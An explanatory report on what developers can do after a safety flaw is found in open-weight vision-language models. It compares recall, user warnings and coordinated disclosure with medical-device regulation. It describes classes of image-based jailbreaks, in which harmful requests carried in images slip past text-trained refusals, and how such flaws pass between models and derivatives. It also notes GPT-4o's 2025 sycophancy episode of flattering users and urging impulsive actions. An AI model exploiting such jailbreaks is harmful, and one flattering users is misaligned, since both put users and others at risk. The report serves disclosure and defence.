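# Managing safety flaws found after release in open-weight multimodal models

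## What it means to find a flaw in weights that are already public

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, they allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. Most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data, so "open source" is usually the wrong name for these models. Someone who has the weights can run the model without an account with the developer. Many open-weight models are now multimodal, meaning that they take in or produce data other than text, such as images, audio or video.

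Developers generally train their models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what this safety training taught it to refuse. If someone finds a jailbreak in a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can update the model for every user. The developer of an open-weight model can update only its own copy. People disagree about what is worth doing after that. Some would recall the model, as a manufacturer recalls a faulty medical device. Others would warn its users, collect reports of harm as drug regulators do, or leave the repair to the people who share and adapt open models. The most pessimistic view is that only decisions made before release matter.

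### How a picture reaches a language model

A vision-language model accepts images and text together and answers in text. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) treats such a model as three components in sequence. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers. A projection module, often a small network, converts those lists into the form the language model uses for text. The language model then processes the converted image together with the user's text and generates a reply.

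*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for the image encoder in Gemma 3, an open-weight model family from Google. The encoder has about 417 million parameters. It divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches. Averaging neighbouring patches reduces the grid to 16 by 16, so the language model receives 256 "visual tokens" for each image. A token is the unit, a word or part of one, in which the model ordinarily takes in text. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL works in much the same way. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that visual tokens go into the language model's context like any other token.

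A model that refuses an unsafe request in text may not refuse it in an image, because of how it was trained. Models learn to refuse in a late stage of training, when developers train the language model on examples of unsafe requests. D'Incà and colleagues write that unsafe multimodal examples are much harder to collect than text ones, so multimodal models typically inherit their refusals from the language model and get little safety training of their own. These refusals carry over to images, but inconsistently. When the researchers amplified the internal signal that accompanies refusal in text, the models they tested refused more unsafe images but also began to refuse safe ones.

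*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an image affects whether a model refuses a request. The study tested ten open models, of 2 to 32 billion parameters, on about 11,300 samples each, combining three kinds of written request with eight image conditions. When the written request was harmful, five of the ten models refused more than 90 per cent of the time in every image condition, and it made little difference whether the image was harmful, blank or missing. When a harmless request came with a harmful image, nine of the ten refused less than 26 per cent of the time. This low refusal rate is acceptable, since a model ought to answer an innocent question even if an unpleasant image accompanies it.

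The results were more worrying when the wording was neutral and only the image carried the harm, with refusal rates ranging from about 10 per cent in one model to 93 per cent in another. In all ten models, the rate was higher when the harmful content appeared in the image as legible text, so words seem to trigger refusal even when they are inside a picture. Developers present four of the ten models as multimodal from the start, so the pattern is not confined to older designs that attach an encoder to a finished language model.

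### A single jailbreak and a jailbreak class

A single jailbreak is one input, which anyone running the model can block once they know it. A jailbreak class is a family of jailbreaks that exploit the same weakness, so blocking one leaves the others working. Whether a flaw is a single jailbreak or a class determines what a repair must achieve and affects how many models need one.

*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) reports four dissimilar image jailbreaks, tested on six leading models. They expose the same gap: safety training on text does not automatically carry over to images. Blocking all four jailbreaks would not close that gap. Because many developers share the way of training that causes it, this kind of flaw can appear in models with no common ancestor. The developer who first learns of it therefore has some reason to think that competitors' models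 are affected too.

By contrast, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 40 open models and found that images optimised to jailbreak one or several models rarely worked on any other, with partial success only between near-identical models. If this were the only evidence, a flaw found by optimisation would be a problem only for one model and its close relatives, and other developers could ignore it.

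*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why some flaws transfer between models and others do not. Take two networks that give the same output for every input but represent those inputs differently. Any change to the input affects both alike, but a change to the internal representation may not. Write the first network's output as w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x and w is the set of weights that turns that representation into an output. Let an invertible matrix Q relate the two networks' representations. Then an arbitrary internal change does the same damage in both networks only if wᵀQ = wᵀ, which an arbitrary Q will not satisfy. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the share of the damage that carries over from the most harmful internal change averages zero, with variance 1/H, so in a large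 network it will nearly always be tiny.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that text is the true input of a vision-language model, while an image acts more like a change to the model's internal numbers. This would explain why text jailbreaks transfer between models and optimised images mostly have not. They also found that image jailbreaks did transfer between models whose representations aligned closely enough.

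An image flaw found in one model may still affect others. Schaeffer and colleagues said only that they had failed to find transferable attacks, not that none exist. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) has since reported image jailbreaks that do transfer between models. A developer who withheld a finding because of the older result would now be taking a risk with other people's products.

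The models that matter most after an open release are close relatives. A derivative is a model made from another by further training, merging or compression. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) reports that the weaknesses of a base vision-language model can persist in versions fine-tuned from it (trained further on new data), including those with added safety training. According to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), vulnerabilities spread only from parent to child, because fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights. A flaw in a base model is therefore a reason to suspect every derivative. Testing a derivative with only the published attack image proves little, because further training may have changed the weights just enough to stop that image from working while leaving the weakness in place.

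### Why the copies cannot be called back

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two 2025 cases from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In the first, an April update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff spent two days watching early usage, internal signals and user feedback. Late on Sunday they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, which immediately softened the worst of the behaviour. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had some 500 million weekly users at the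 time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and none of them had to install anything.

OpenAI could have used the same means against a jailbreak that it used against sycophancy. It could see how people were using the model and change the model's instructions overnight, and it controlled every copy.

In August 2025 OpenAI also released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller sibling as open-weight models. Both handle text only, so the comparison concerns only how they were released. According to OpenAI's help pages, the models are not available in ChatGPT or through its API; people run them on their own machines or with hosting frameworks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that once the models are out, determined attackers can train them to get round refusals, and OpenAI can neither add mitigations nor "revoke access". Casper and colleagues call the release "not reversible"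 and report that gpt-oss-120b is downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the best-known host (a site that stores models for download).

A host can delete its file, but Bengio and colleagues see no way to roll back all the copies that people already have. The developer can release a patch, meaning a change to the weights or an added component meant to remove a flaw, but cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt it. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody monitors open models centrally and that even researchers struggle to establish where they have spread, so the developer cannot be sure whom to offer the patch to.

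### Two groups whom a flaw concerns

Whether that offer is worth making depends on who holds the copy. One kind of holder is a deployer, a person or organisation that runs a model in a product or service. For example, an insurer might let customers upload photographs of damaged cars and have a vision-language model describe them. If the model is vulnerable to a class of jailbreaks that works through images, any customer can use it to attack the insurer's product. The insurer does not want this weakness, but acquired it with the weights.

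A deployer like this has good reason to accept help, and it can also do some things itself. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss says that in some settings developers and enterprises will have to add their own safeguards to match those built into OpenAI's products. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* found that a text filter on the model's replies catches the vast majority of the image jailbreaks described above. But the deployer often lacks knowledge of the model it is running. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a study of small text models that others had fine-tuned, describes organisations that must decide whether to deploy, block or patch a model when they have only an incomplete account of how its supplier made it.

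The second group is people who run their own copy and want the harmful output themselves. They will not install a patch, they can switch off a filter, and they may learn something from a detailed warning. Some do not need a jailbreak, since further training can remove a model's safeguards altogether. Others lack the expertise to do this. Bengio and colleagues observe that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, while highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern. A jailbreak that requires only a prepared picture could matter a good deal to someone who wants the output but does not know how to train a model.

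The customer who attacks the insurer may want the same output as a member of the second group, but does not control the insurer's copy of the model. The insurer can stop the attack on its own service, though it cannot prevent the same person from downloading the model and trying again at home.

### An invented case

The following case and its figures are hypothetical. A company releases a vision-language model with open weights. Over the next seven months, people download it 2 million times and publish 3,000 derivatives. An outside research team then finds a class of jailbreaks in which the model complies with a range of requests sent as images that it refuses as text. The team tells the company privately. Some of the downloaded copies are in products like the insurer's, and others belong to people who would exploit the flaw if they learned of it.

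The download figure is realistic. Baidu released Unlimited-OCR, a vision-language model for reading documents, on 19 June 2026, and it had 1.85 million downloads by mid-July, according to Hugging Face's *Release Report* (2026). The number of derivatives is somewhat high for one model. *Safety Direction Adapter* counted about 2,700 tagged derivatives across four popular small text models. Open models as a whole have a great many derivatives, though. Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's statement that its more than 460 Qwen models had over 300,000.

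The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* compares Alibaba's count of Qwen derivatives with Hugging Face's, which was 151,448. The two counts differ by a factor of two, so the company in the invented case should not put much trust in its count of 3,000 derivatives, which also leaves out any that were kept private. The 2 million downloads are an equally poor count of users, because one firm may download the same file a hundred times for automated tests, and another may download it once and copy it to a thousand machines.

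## The view that a flawed model should be recalled like a medical device

Under US law, a manufacturer can recall a medical device without taking it back, by repairing it, changing its settings or relabelling it while it stays with the user. The developer of an open-weight model cannot retrieve 2 million downloaded copies, but it might be able to make similar corrections, at least for deployers who want its help.

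### Why some people want a power of recall

The argument starts from the limits of testing. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives several reasons why developers will miss some serious risks before release. Methods for assessing models are immature, and no test can cover every use of a general-purpose model. Some failures appear only when a determined attacker targets the model or when it interacts with other systems. Models can also become more capable after release, as people find better ways to prompt them and connect them to tools. A developer who accepts these reasons needs a plan for dealing with flaws found after release.

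O'Brien and colleagues propose a graded set of responses. A developer could block particular users, limit how often people use the model, filter its outputs or remove capabilities, prohibit risky uses, or shut the model down. It would agree these measures with customers in advance and decide who can authorize them. Companies have shut models down before. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours, and Meta took down its language model Galactica after three days. Neither had been out long enough for many other products to depend on it, and O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate more once customers have built on a model. They also mention a US Senate hearing at which Senator Richard Blumenthal, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Anthropic's Dario Amodei discussed the need for ways to recall dangerous models.

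The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed 20 experts on what AI regulators could learn from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices. Its report, *Safe before sale* (2023), concludes that foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products, are at least as complex as the riskiest medical devices and may do as much harm. A fault in one such model can spread to every product built on it.

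The institute mainly recommends approval before release, but it also wants the law to compel developers and deployers to restrict, suspend or retire a model that proves harmful or insecure after release, using standard criteria. Hosts would remove models that posed serious risks and tell the regulator about any they could not take down. The institute acknowledges that it interviewed a small sample of people, many of whom may strongly favour FDA-style regulation.

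The best argument for recall, in my-own-company terms or a regulator's, is that it assigns work to someone.

 

With a recall duty, a developer's managers and a regulator would both know who has to assess the fault, find the people affected, tell them what to do and check that they did it. Without one, the developer of an open-weight model can post a notice and do nothing more.

Neither proposal claims to have solved the problem for open weights. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-source models from their proposal because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable". In one of their invented scenarios, a company's weights leak and attackers use the leaked model to defeat the safeguards on a second company's model. The second company shuts down its own model and trains its defences against a copy of the leaked one, but nobody recalls the leaked model. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists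 the feasibility of FDA-style recalls for foundation models among its open questions.

### How a US device recall works

The FDA's recall rules are in three parts of the US Code of Federal Regulations (CFR). Part 7 gives guidance on voluntary recalls, Part 806 requires firms to report certain actions, and Part 810 covers recalls that the FDA orders.

The FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* defines a recall as a firm's removal or correction of a marketed product that breaks the laws the agency enforces, where the agency would otherwise take legal action. Almost all recalls are voluntary. A firm that acts because it believes its product breaks the law must tell the FDA immediately, but it can start the recall before the agency has reviewed its plans. Part 806 also gives firms ten working days to report any correction or removal they began to reduce a risk to health, even if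 a user's error caused the problem. A jailbreak is deliberate misuse rather than error, but the rule is a useful precedent because a manufacturer cannot avoid reporting a hazard by blaming the user.

The FDA then evaluates the hazard by considering whether the product has already injured anyone, who is exposed to it, which of them are most at risk, and how serious and likely the harm is. Similar questions suit a class of jailbreaks fairly well. A developer could ask whether anyone has exploited the flaw, what kinds of request it lets through, and who would be harmed if the model complied.

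Based on this evaluation, the FDA puts the recall in one of three classes. In Class I, the product has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm to health or death. In Class II, the harm would be temporary or reversible, or the chance of serious harm is remote. In Class III, the product is unlikely to harm anyone's health. (The FDA's classes for devices themselves run the other way, with Class III the riskiest.) *RecallRisk-BERT* (Atalay and Yigit-Sert, 2026) analysed 54,165 recall records from November 2002 to October 2025, of which 7.9 per cent were Class I, 87.5 per cent Class II and 4.6 per cent Class III. One recall can generate several records, so these are not exact shares of recalls, but they show that the procedure mostly deals with moderate hazards. A recall system for models would presumably also be used mostly for flaws well short of catastrophe.

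The firm must also choose between a removal, which takes the device away from where people use or sell it, and a correction, which deals with the problem on the spot. The FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* lists actions that may count as recalls, including inspecting or repairing a device, adjusting its settings, relabelling it, notifying patients and monitoring their health. A recalled implant does not always have to come out. If it might fail unexpectedly, companies often ask doctors to discuss with their patients whether removing it would be riskier than leaving it in.

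Next, the firm decides how far down the distribution chain the recall should go, whether to wholesalers, to retailers or all the way to users. It writes to its direct customers, much as a European manufacturer sends a field safety notice. The letter should identify the product by details such as its lot or serial number, explain the hazard briefly, give specific instructions and offer an easy way to reply. Customers who have passed the product on should notify their own customers. The firm should follow up with anyone who does not respond. In urgent cases, if these methods seem inadequate, the FDA can issue a public warning.

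After sending recall letters, the firm carries out effectiveness checks to verify that the recipients, whom the FDA calls consignees, have received the notice and acted on it. These checks cover every consignee at Level A, more than 10 per cent but not all at Level B, 10 per cent at Level C, 2 per cent at Level D and none at Level E. The firm also reports to the FDA, generally every two to four weeks, on how many consignees it has notified, how many have replied and how many products it has accounted for. The FDA ends the recall when the firm has made all reasonable efforts and it is reasonable to assume that the products have been removed or corrected, even if the firm cannot prove that it reached every unit.

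If a firm refuses to act, the FDA can force it to. The FDA's *Medical Device Recall Authority* (1996) traces this power to the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990. Under the FDA's *21 CFR Part 810*, the agency must first find a reasonable probability, meaning more likely than not, that the device would cause serious harm to health or death. It can then order the firm to stop distributing the device and to tell health professionals and hospitals to stop using it. The firm can ask for a hearing or a written review before the FDA turns that order into a recall. The FDA has rarely had to require a recall.

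It is unclear how the "more likely than not" test would apply to a jailbreak. Any single copy of a model is unlikely to contribute to a disaster, but the chance that at least one will is much higher when millions are in circulation. A recall law for models would have to specify which probability the test uses.

Even a compulsory recall has limits. The FDA cannot order a firm to take a device back from individuals, although the order must provide for telling the people at risk. It also cannot order a recall from hospitals if taking the device away would endanger health more than leaving it, unless an equivalent replacement is immediately available. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down an AI model on which other services depend could cause serious economic harm or, in some industries, even deaths. They want developers and critical customers to arrange fallbacks beforehand.

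### The records behind a recall

A recall works only if the firm can find its products and their owners can recognise them. Many devices therefore carry a unique device identifier. Its fixed part identifies the model of device and the company that labels it, and its variable part can give the lot, serial number, date of manufacture or expiry date. With both parts, a hospital can tell whether a pump in its storeroom belongs to a faulty batch.

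Firms also need to know where the devices went. The FDA advises them to keep distribution records for longer than the product's shelf life and expected use. RAPS's *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices*, a guide from a professional society for regulatory staff, explains that the FDA can also order manufacturers to track a Class II or Class III device if its failure could seriously harm health, if it is an implant meant to stay in the body for more than a year, or if it is a life-supporting device that people use outside hospitals and similar facilities.

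Good records still take effort to use, and the medical device recall system still had unconnected parts after decades of development. AHRMM (2021), an association of hospital supply managers, called for linking the FDA's database of device identifiers to its recall data, and for structured electronic data that hospitals could use. It also wanted hospitals and manufacturers to learn how identifiers could help them track devices during recalls.

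### A recall that left most of the product in place

The 2007 recall of Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis leads is an example of correcting a device that is dangerous to remove. Leads are wires that carry the heart's electrical signals to an implanted defibrillator and deliver a shock if the heart's rhythm becomes life-threatening. Sprint Fidelis leads were prone to fracture, and a fractured lead could give a patient painful, unnecessary shocks or fail to deliver a needed one.

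Medtronic stopped selling the leads and asked for unused ones back. Removing a lead already in a patient can injure the heart or a major vein. For most patients, that risk outweighed the risk of a fracture, so doctors left working leads in place. They monitored the patients and adjusted the defibrillators' settings to give earlier warning of a fracture. Medtronic later provided software that doctors could load into many of the implanted defibrillators without surgery, which improved the chance of detecting a failing lead in time. The FDA treated these measures as a Class I recall, even though most of the leads were never returned.

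The developer of a flawed open-weight model could stop distributing it, as Medtronic stopped selling the lead, and help deployers add filters or monitoring around the copies they already have. The flaw would remain in the weights but do less damage.

This comparison depends on the patients' circumstances, though. Their doctors knew which lead they had, they came to clinics for check-ups, and they had every reason to want the fault caught. A deployer such as the insurer in the invented case also wants the fault caught, but may never have been in touch with the developer. Someone who downloaded the model to misuse it is unlike the patients in all these ways.

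### The European power to recall a model

The European Union has gone further than the United States in writing model recall into law. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model (roughly, the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market) restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also request that the provider comply with its other duties or reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation. It may begin with a structured dialogue, in which the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

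The Commission can enforce the measures it requests under Article 93, because Article 101 allows it to fine a provider that does not comply. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 contains no exception for open-weight models.

The Act does not explain what recalling a model means, however. Article 3 defines recall only for AI systems, the finished products that people build around models. It covers any measure that aims to return a system to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use after deployers have received it. This is broader than the usual European meaning of recall, which is getting a product back from its users. If the definition were applied to open weights by analogy, the developer still could not complete a recall alone, because only the person running a copy can take it out of service.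 But since the definition covers measures that aim at these results, a provider might argue that a serious attempt to reach deployers was enough. Restriction and withdrawal are easier to carry out because the developer can at least delete its own upload, though this may not reduce the model's use.

Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Four months is too short to establish in practice what a provider of downloadable weights must do to comply.

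### What recall needs from an open-weight model

A recall needs a firm that will take responsibility for the product. The base model usually has one, but its derivatives may have thousands of different makers. Some are companies with customers, and others are individuals who uploaded a file once and lost interest. Device law addresses part of this problem by requiring a manufacturer that stops making a device to keep its records of certain corrections for two years beyond the device's expected life, or hand them to whoever takes over the product. A hobbyist who publishes a merged model has no comparable obligation.

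It is also hard to identify the affected copies. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, identifies an exact version of the weights, so it can easily serve as the fixed part of a device identifier. The variable part has no natural equivalent, because all copies of the file are identical and no serial number distinguishes the insurer's copy from an attacker's. The checksum also changes whenever someone alters the weights, so it cannot be used to tell whether a derivative has inherited the flaw. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests attaching identifiers to computer chips, which regulators can track like other physical goods. A register of chips could help to expose large training runs, but it would not show who was running a particular downloaded model.

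The developer's distribution records are also a poor way to find deployers. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, note that cloud companies hosting open-weight models still receive and process data about how the models are used. These companies could therefore help to find some deployers, although their customers often expect privacy. But people can also run the weights on their own hardware, and Stein and colleagues expect that collecting usage data at scale from so many small operators will be difficult.

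The recall approach works better for remedies. A correction can be a new setting or a new label, so the developer can act before repairing the weights. It can recommend a filter straight away and offer a patch later. O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish containing an incident from fixing its cause, and they note that the fix often still matters after containment has failed. They also warn that developers must test whether a repair has worked and whether it has created new problems. A deployer would need to repeat some of that testing, especially if it had modified the model.

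The medical comparison is weakest when the person holding a copy of the model refuses the remedy, because then no remedy will help. A patient with a faulty implant bears most of the risk, so it makes sense to let the patient decide whether to keep it, but someone who exploits a jailbreak puts other people at risk. The rule against ordering recalls from individuals is humane for patients, but for models it would exempt many of the people whose copies are most worrying. Dropping the rule would achieve little, since a regulator would still have to find those people.

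Finally, the developer has to know when the recall is finished. Even the light check at Level C, which covers 10 per cent of consignees, requires a list of consignees to choose from. A developer can list the deployers it knows and check all of them, but it cannot express the result as a share of all copies in use, because nobody knows that total.

In the invented case, the company would stop offering the flawed model and assess how dangerous the unlocked requests were. It would then write to every deployer it could identify, name the affected versions and recommend filtering the model's replies until a patch was ready. It would also ask the publishers of the 3,000 derivatives to test their versions and pass the notice on. If it identified 400 deployers, including the insurer, and 300 confirmed they had installed the filter, the company would have protected 300 services and would know which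 100 to follow up with. That would be well worth the effort. The company could eventually close the recall for those 400 deployers, but it could not justifiably tell a regulator that it had dealt with the rest of the 2 million downloads.

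## The view that users should be warned

The company in the invented case cannot repair 2 million copies of its model, but it can publish a warning that anyone running a copy can read. It can do this without the addresses it would need to send recall letters or the access it would need to repair the copies. The developer can send the warning to hosts, who can pass it to deployers, who can pass it to their customers, much as they did with the weights. An engineer who downloaded the model anonymously can still find the warning by searching for the model's name.

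After a warning, the decision still rests with whoever controls the copy. A warning does not stop people who want the harmful output. The case for warning the insurer and similar deployers is strong if enough of them read the notice and act on it.

### How European device makers warn their users

Article 87 of the European Union's medical device law, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), requires manufacturers to report serious incidents to the national authority. An incident may be, for example, a malfunction or a gap in the instructions. It is serious if it led, or might lead, to a death, a serious decline in someone's health or a serious public health threat. Manufacturers usually have 15 days to report a serious incident, but they have 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious decline in health, and 2 days for a serious public health threat.

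These are maximums, because the manufacturer must report immediately once a link with its device is reasonably possible. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023), non-binding guidance from a body of national representatives, counts these limits in calendar days. The count runs from the day after the first employee hears of the problem, however long the investigation takes. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident qualifies must still report it, and may send an incomplete report first. A pending reform would extend the 15-day limit to 30 days for certain incidents, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) records that the European Parliament aims to vote on its position on the reform in early 2027.

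If a manufacturer finds a systematic fault that could lead to an incident, it must start a field safety corrective action, even if no incident has happened yet. This is any step it takes to prevent a serious incident or make one less likely, such as a recall, a software update or advice on how to use the device. Except in urgent cases, the manufacturer tells the authority before it begins. This route would suit the invented case better than incident reporting, because researchers found the flaw before anyone had reported harm from it.

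However, the device rules are hard to apply to deliberate misuse. The Medical Device Coordination Group calls a deliberate violation of a device's intended use "abnormal use". The manufacturer must record such use in its own quality system, and may find from those records that it needs to take corrective action. Yet the same guidance lists a cyberattack on life-supporting devices as an example of a serious public health threat, which carries the two-day deadline. Because a jailbreak resembles both abnormal use and a cyberattack, a warning duty for models would have to state that it covers deliberate misuse. Otherwise, developers could classify every jailbreak as abnormal use and record it only internally.

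Once the manufacturer takes corrective action, it must send users a field safety notice without delay. "Users" covers hospitals, health professionals and patients who use the device, and anyone who installs or maintains it. Under Article 89 of the European Union's regulation, the notice must identify the manufacturer and the affected devices, explain the malfunction and its risks clearly "without understating the level of risk", and set out everything users should do. The manufacturer normally sends a draft to the authority first. The authority has two weekdays to comment, according to QbD Group's *Second revision to MDCG 2023-3 Guidance document released*. The manufacturer must also enter the notice in a publicly searchable EU database.

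*Questions and Answers to fill in the Field Safety Notice (FSN)* (2018), the guide to the common European template for notices to health professionals, recommends giving enough information to protect users but not so much that it confuses them. The template has fields for the likelihood of the problem, the risk that remains if the reader follows the advice, and the date by which the reader should act. A manufacturer still developing a software upgrade can enter "unknown at present" as the completion date. The template also includes a request that recipients forward the notice to any organisation they have transferred the device to. For an open-weight model, such a request may be the only way to reach deployers who got their copy from someone other than the developer.

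### Insulin pumps that could not be updated

Medtronic, which made the Sprint Fidelis leads, also sold MiniMed insulin pumps, which deliver insulin throughout the day. The FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) warned that someone nearby could connect to some of these pumps wirelessly and make them deliver too much insulin or none. The FDA knew of no patients harmed in this way. Medtronic could not update the pumps, so the FDA advised patients to switch to better-protected models. The American Hospital Association (2019) reported that Medtronic would offer alternatives to an estimated 4,000 US patients.

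The warning listed the affected models and software versions, which included every version of some models and only the older versions of others. It told patients how to check their version and what to do while they waited for a replacement, such as keeping the pump's serial number private, watching their blood glucose closely and cancelling any unintended dose. Patients could follow this advice without knowing how an attack worked, and an attacker would learn little from it.

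Security staff received a separate warning about the same flaw. *Medtronic MiniMed 508 and Paradigm Series Insulin Pumps*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, rated the flaw's severity at 7.1 out of 10 on a standard scale. Users of an open-weight model need both kinds of notice, because the person who decides whether the insurer keeps using the model may not be able to install a filter.

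The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Medtronic MiniMed Paradigm Model MMT522K Insulin Pump* (2020) covers one model, of which only 38 pumps were on the US market. Medtronic wrote to customers by post and email in June 2019. More than three years later, in January 2023, it wrote again with a form to sign and return. The FDA's record still lists the recall as open.

MiniMed is a close precedent for a flaw in public weights, since the maker had no repair to offer. But an attacker had to get near a patient's pump, whereas someone with a copy of a model can experiment on it in private for as long as they like. Medtronic could also supply a safer pump, while a deployer that switches models may find the same flaw in the new one.

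### How the software industry handles the same problem

Software companies have their own procedure, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker, or to a coordinator that contacts every maker the flaw affects. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has operated since 1988. Everyone who knows about the flaw then keeps it from the public while the makers prepare fixes, a period called an embargo. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the traditional embargo as lasting a few months, during which researchers could still share the finding privately with affected parties. When the embargo ends, the maker or coordinator publishes an advisory that describes the flaw and the remedy.

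Advisories usually identify a flaw by its Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number. The MiniMed flaw is CVE-2019-10964. A shared number lets a company check whether two advisories concern the same problem and search its own systems for affected products. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that more than 530 organisations can issue CVE numbers, and that software developers are struggling with a flood of vulnerability reports, some of them wrong.

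It is uncertain whether a jailbreak can have a CVE number. The chip maker NVIDIA points out that CVE policy requires a weakness that breaks a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and argues that the real vulnerabilities usually lie in the software around a model, so a number for the model itself is normally a mistake. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* reports that Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the institute that runs CERT/CC, expects to use CVE numbers and advisories for AI flaws. NVIDIA has a point about the definition, since a model that answers a request it should have refused has not necessarily leaked data or stopped working. But deployers still need a single name for each flaw, and a coordinator can assign one without deciding whether jailbreaks qualify for CVE numbers.

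The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published a warning about two jailbreaks on 25 April 2025, in a note titled *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211). One jailbreak affected services from eight companies, and the other affected seven of the same eight. CERT/CC had notified five companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, so the first five had 50 days' notice and X had 17. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own but added that their presence in so many systems increases the risk.

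According to the note, various vendors had provided statements and changed their services, but its entries for individual companies include a statement only from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer. DeepSeek called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in its architecture. Its entry is marked "Not Affected" for the first jailbreak, although the note elsewhere lists DeepSeek among the services affected. Software makers and coordinators can normally agree on whether a product has a flaw, but in this case they had not agreed on what would count as one.

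The note would also have been of little use to someone running downloaded weights. It names companies and services but no model versions, and the remedy it describes consists of changes companies had made to their own services. DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral also publish weights, and changing a hosted service does not change downloaded copies.

### A reporting system for flaws that developers share

A month before that note appeared, 34 authors had proposed a more regular system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). They argue that AI developers lag far behind the software industry in handling reports from outsiders, and they want researchers to use a standard flaw report. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, explains that the report would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the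 policies it violates. It would also state how often the bad output appears, which matters because a model may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth.

Second, the group asks developers to promise not to sue researchers who follow published rules, because a developer's terms of service may forbid the probing that uncovers flaws. This promise matters less for open-weight models, because a researcher can test a downloaded copy without an account, though a licence may still impose conditions.

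The group also proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center for flaws that affect many developers. The center would send each report to the relevant developers, hosts, app makers and government agencies, set the length of the embargo, and eventually inform the public. Including hosts is important for open weights because they control the model's download page and could display a warning there.

Part of this system now exists. In July 2026 several members of the group released FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool. Its paper, *FLARE-AI* (2026), draws on a survey of 12 existing reporting systems and advice from 49 experts. Users must complete six fields and can complete up to 30, and the tool produces a report that other organisations' software can read. Reports can go to CERT/CC, whose staff decide whether to coordinate a disclosure. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*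 (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the tool as a demonstration that so far delivers reports to only a few organisations. An industry alliance has also drafted SAFE, a confidential channel that would notify parties affected by AI incidents, though SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in August that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance.

Many developers still have no suitable way to receive reports of flaws. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks, and their main bounty programmes bind researchers to secrecy indefinitely. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google relies instead on feedback buttons inside its products, which are missing from a downloaded copy of Gemma. Barton-Cooper and Gleave both work for organisations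 that support or carry out outside testing, so they have an interest in better terms, but anyone can check the exclusions.

### Attackers can read the notice too

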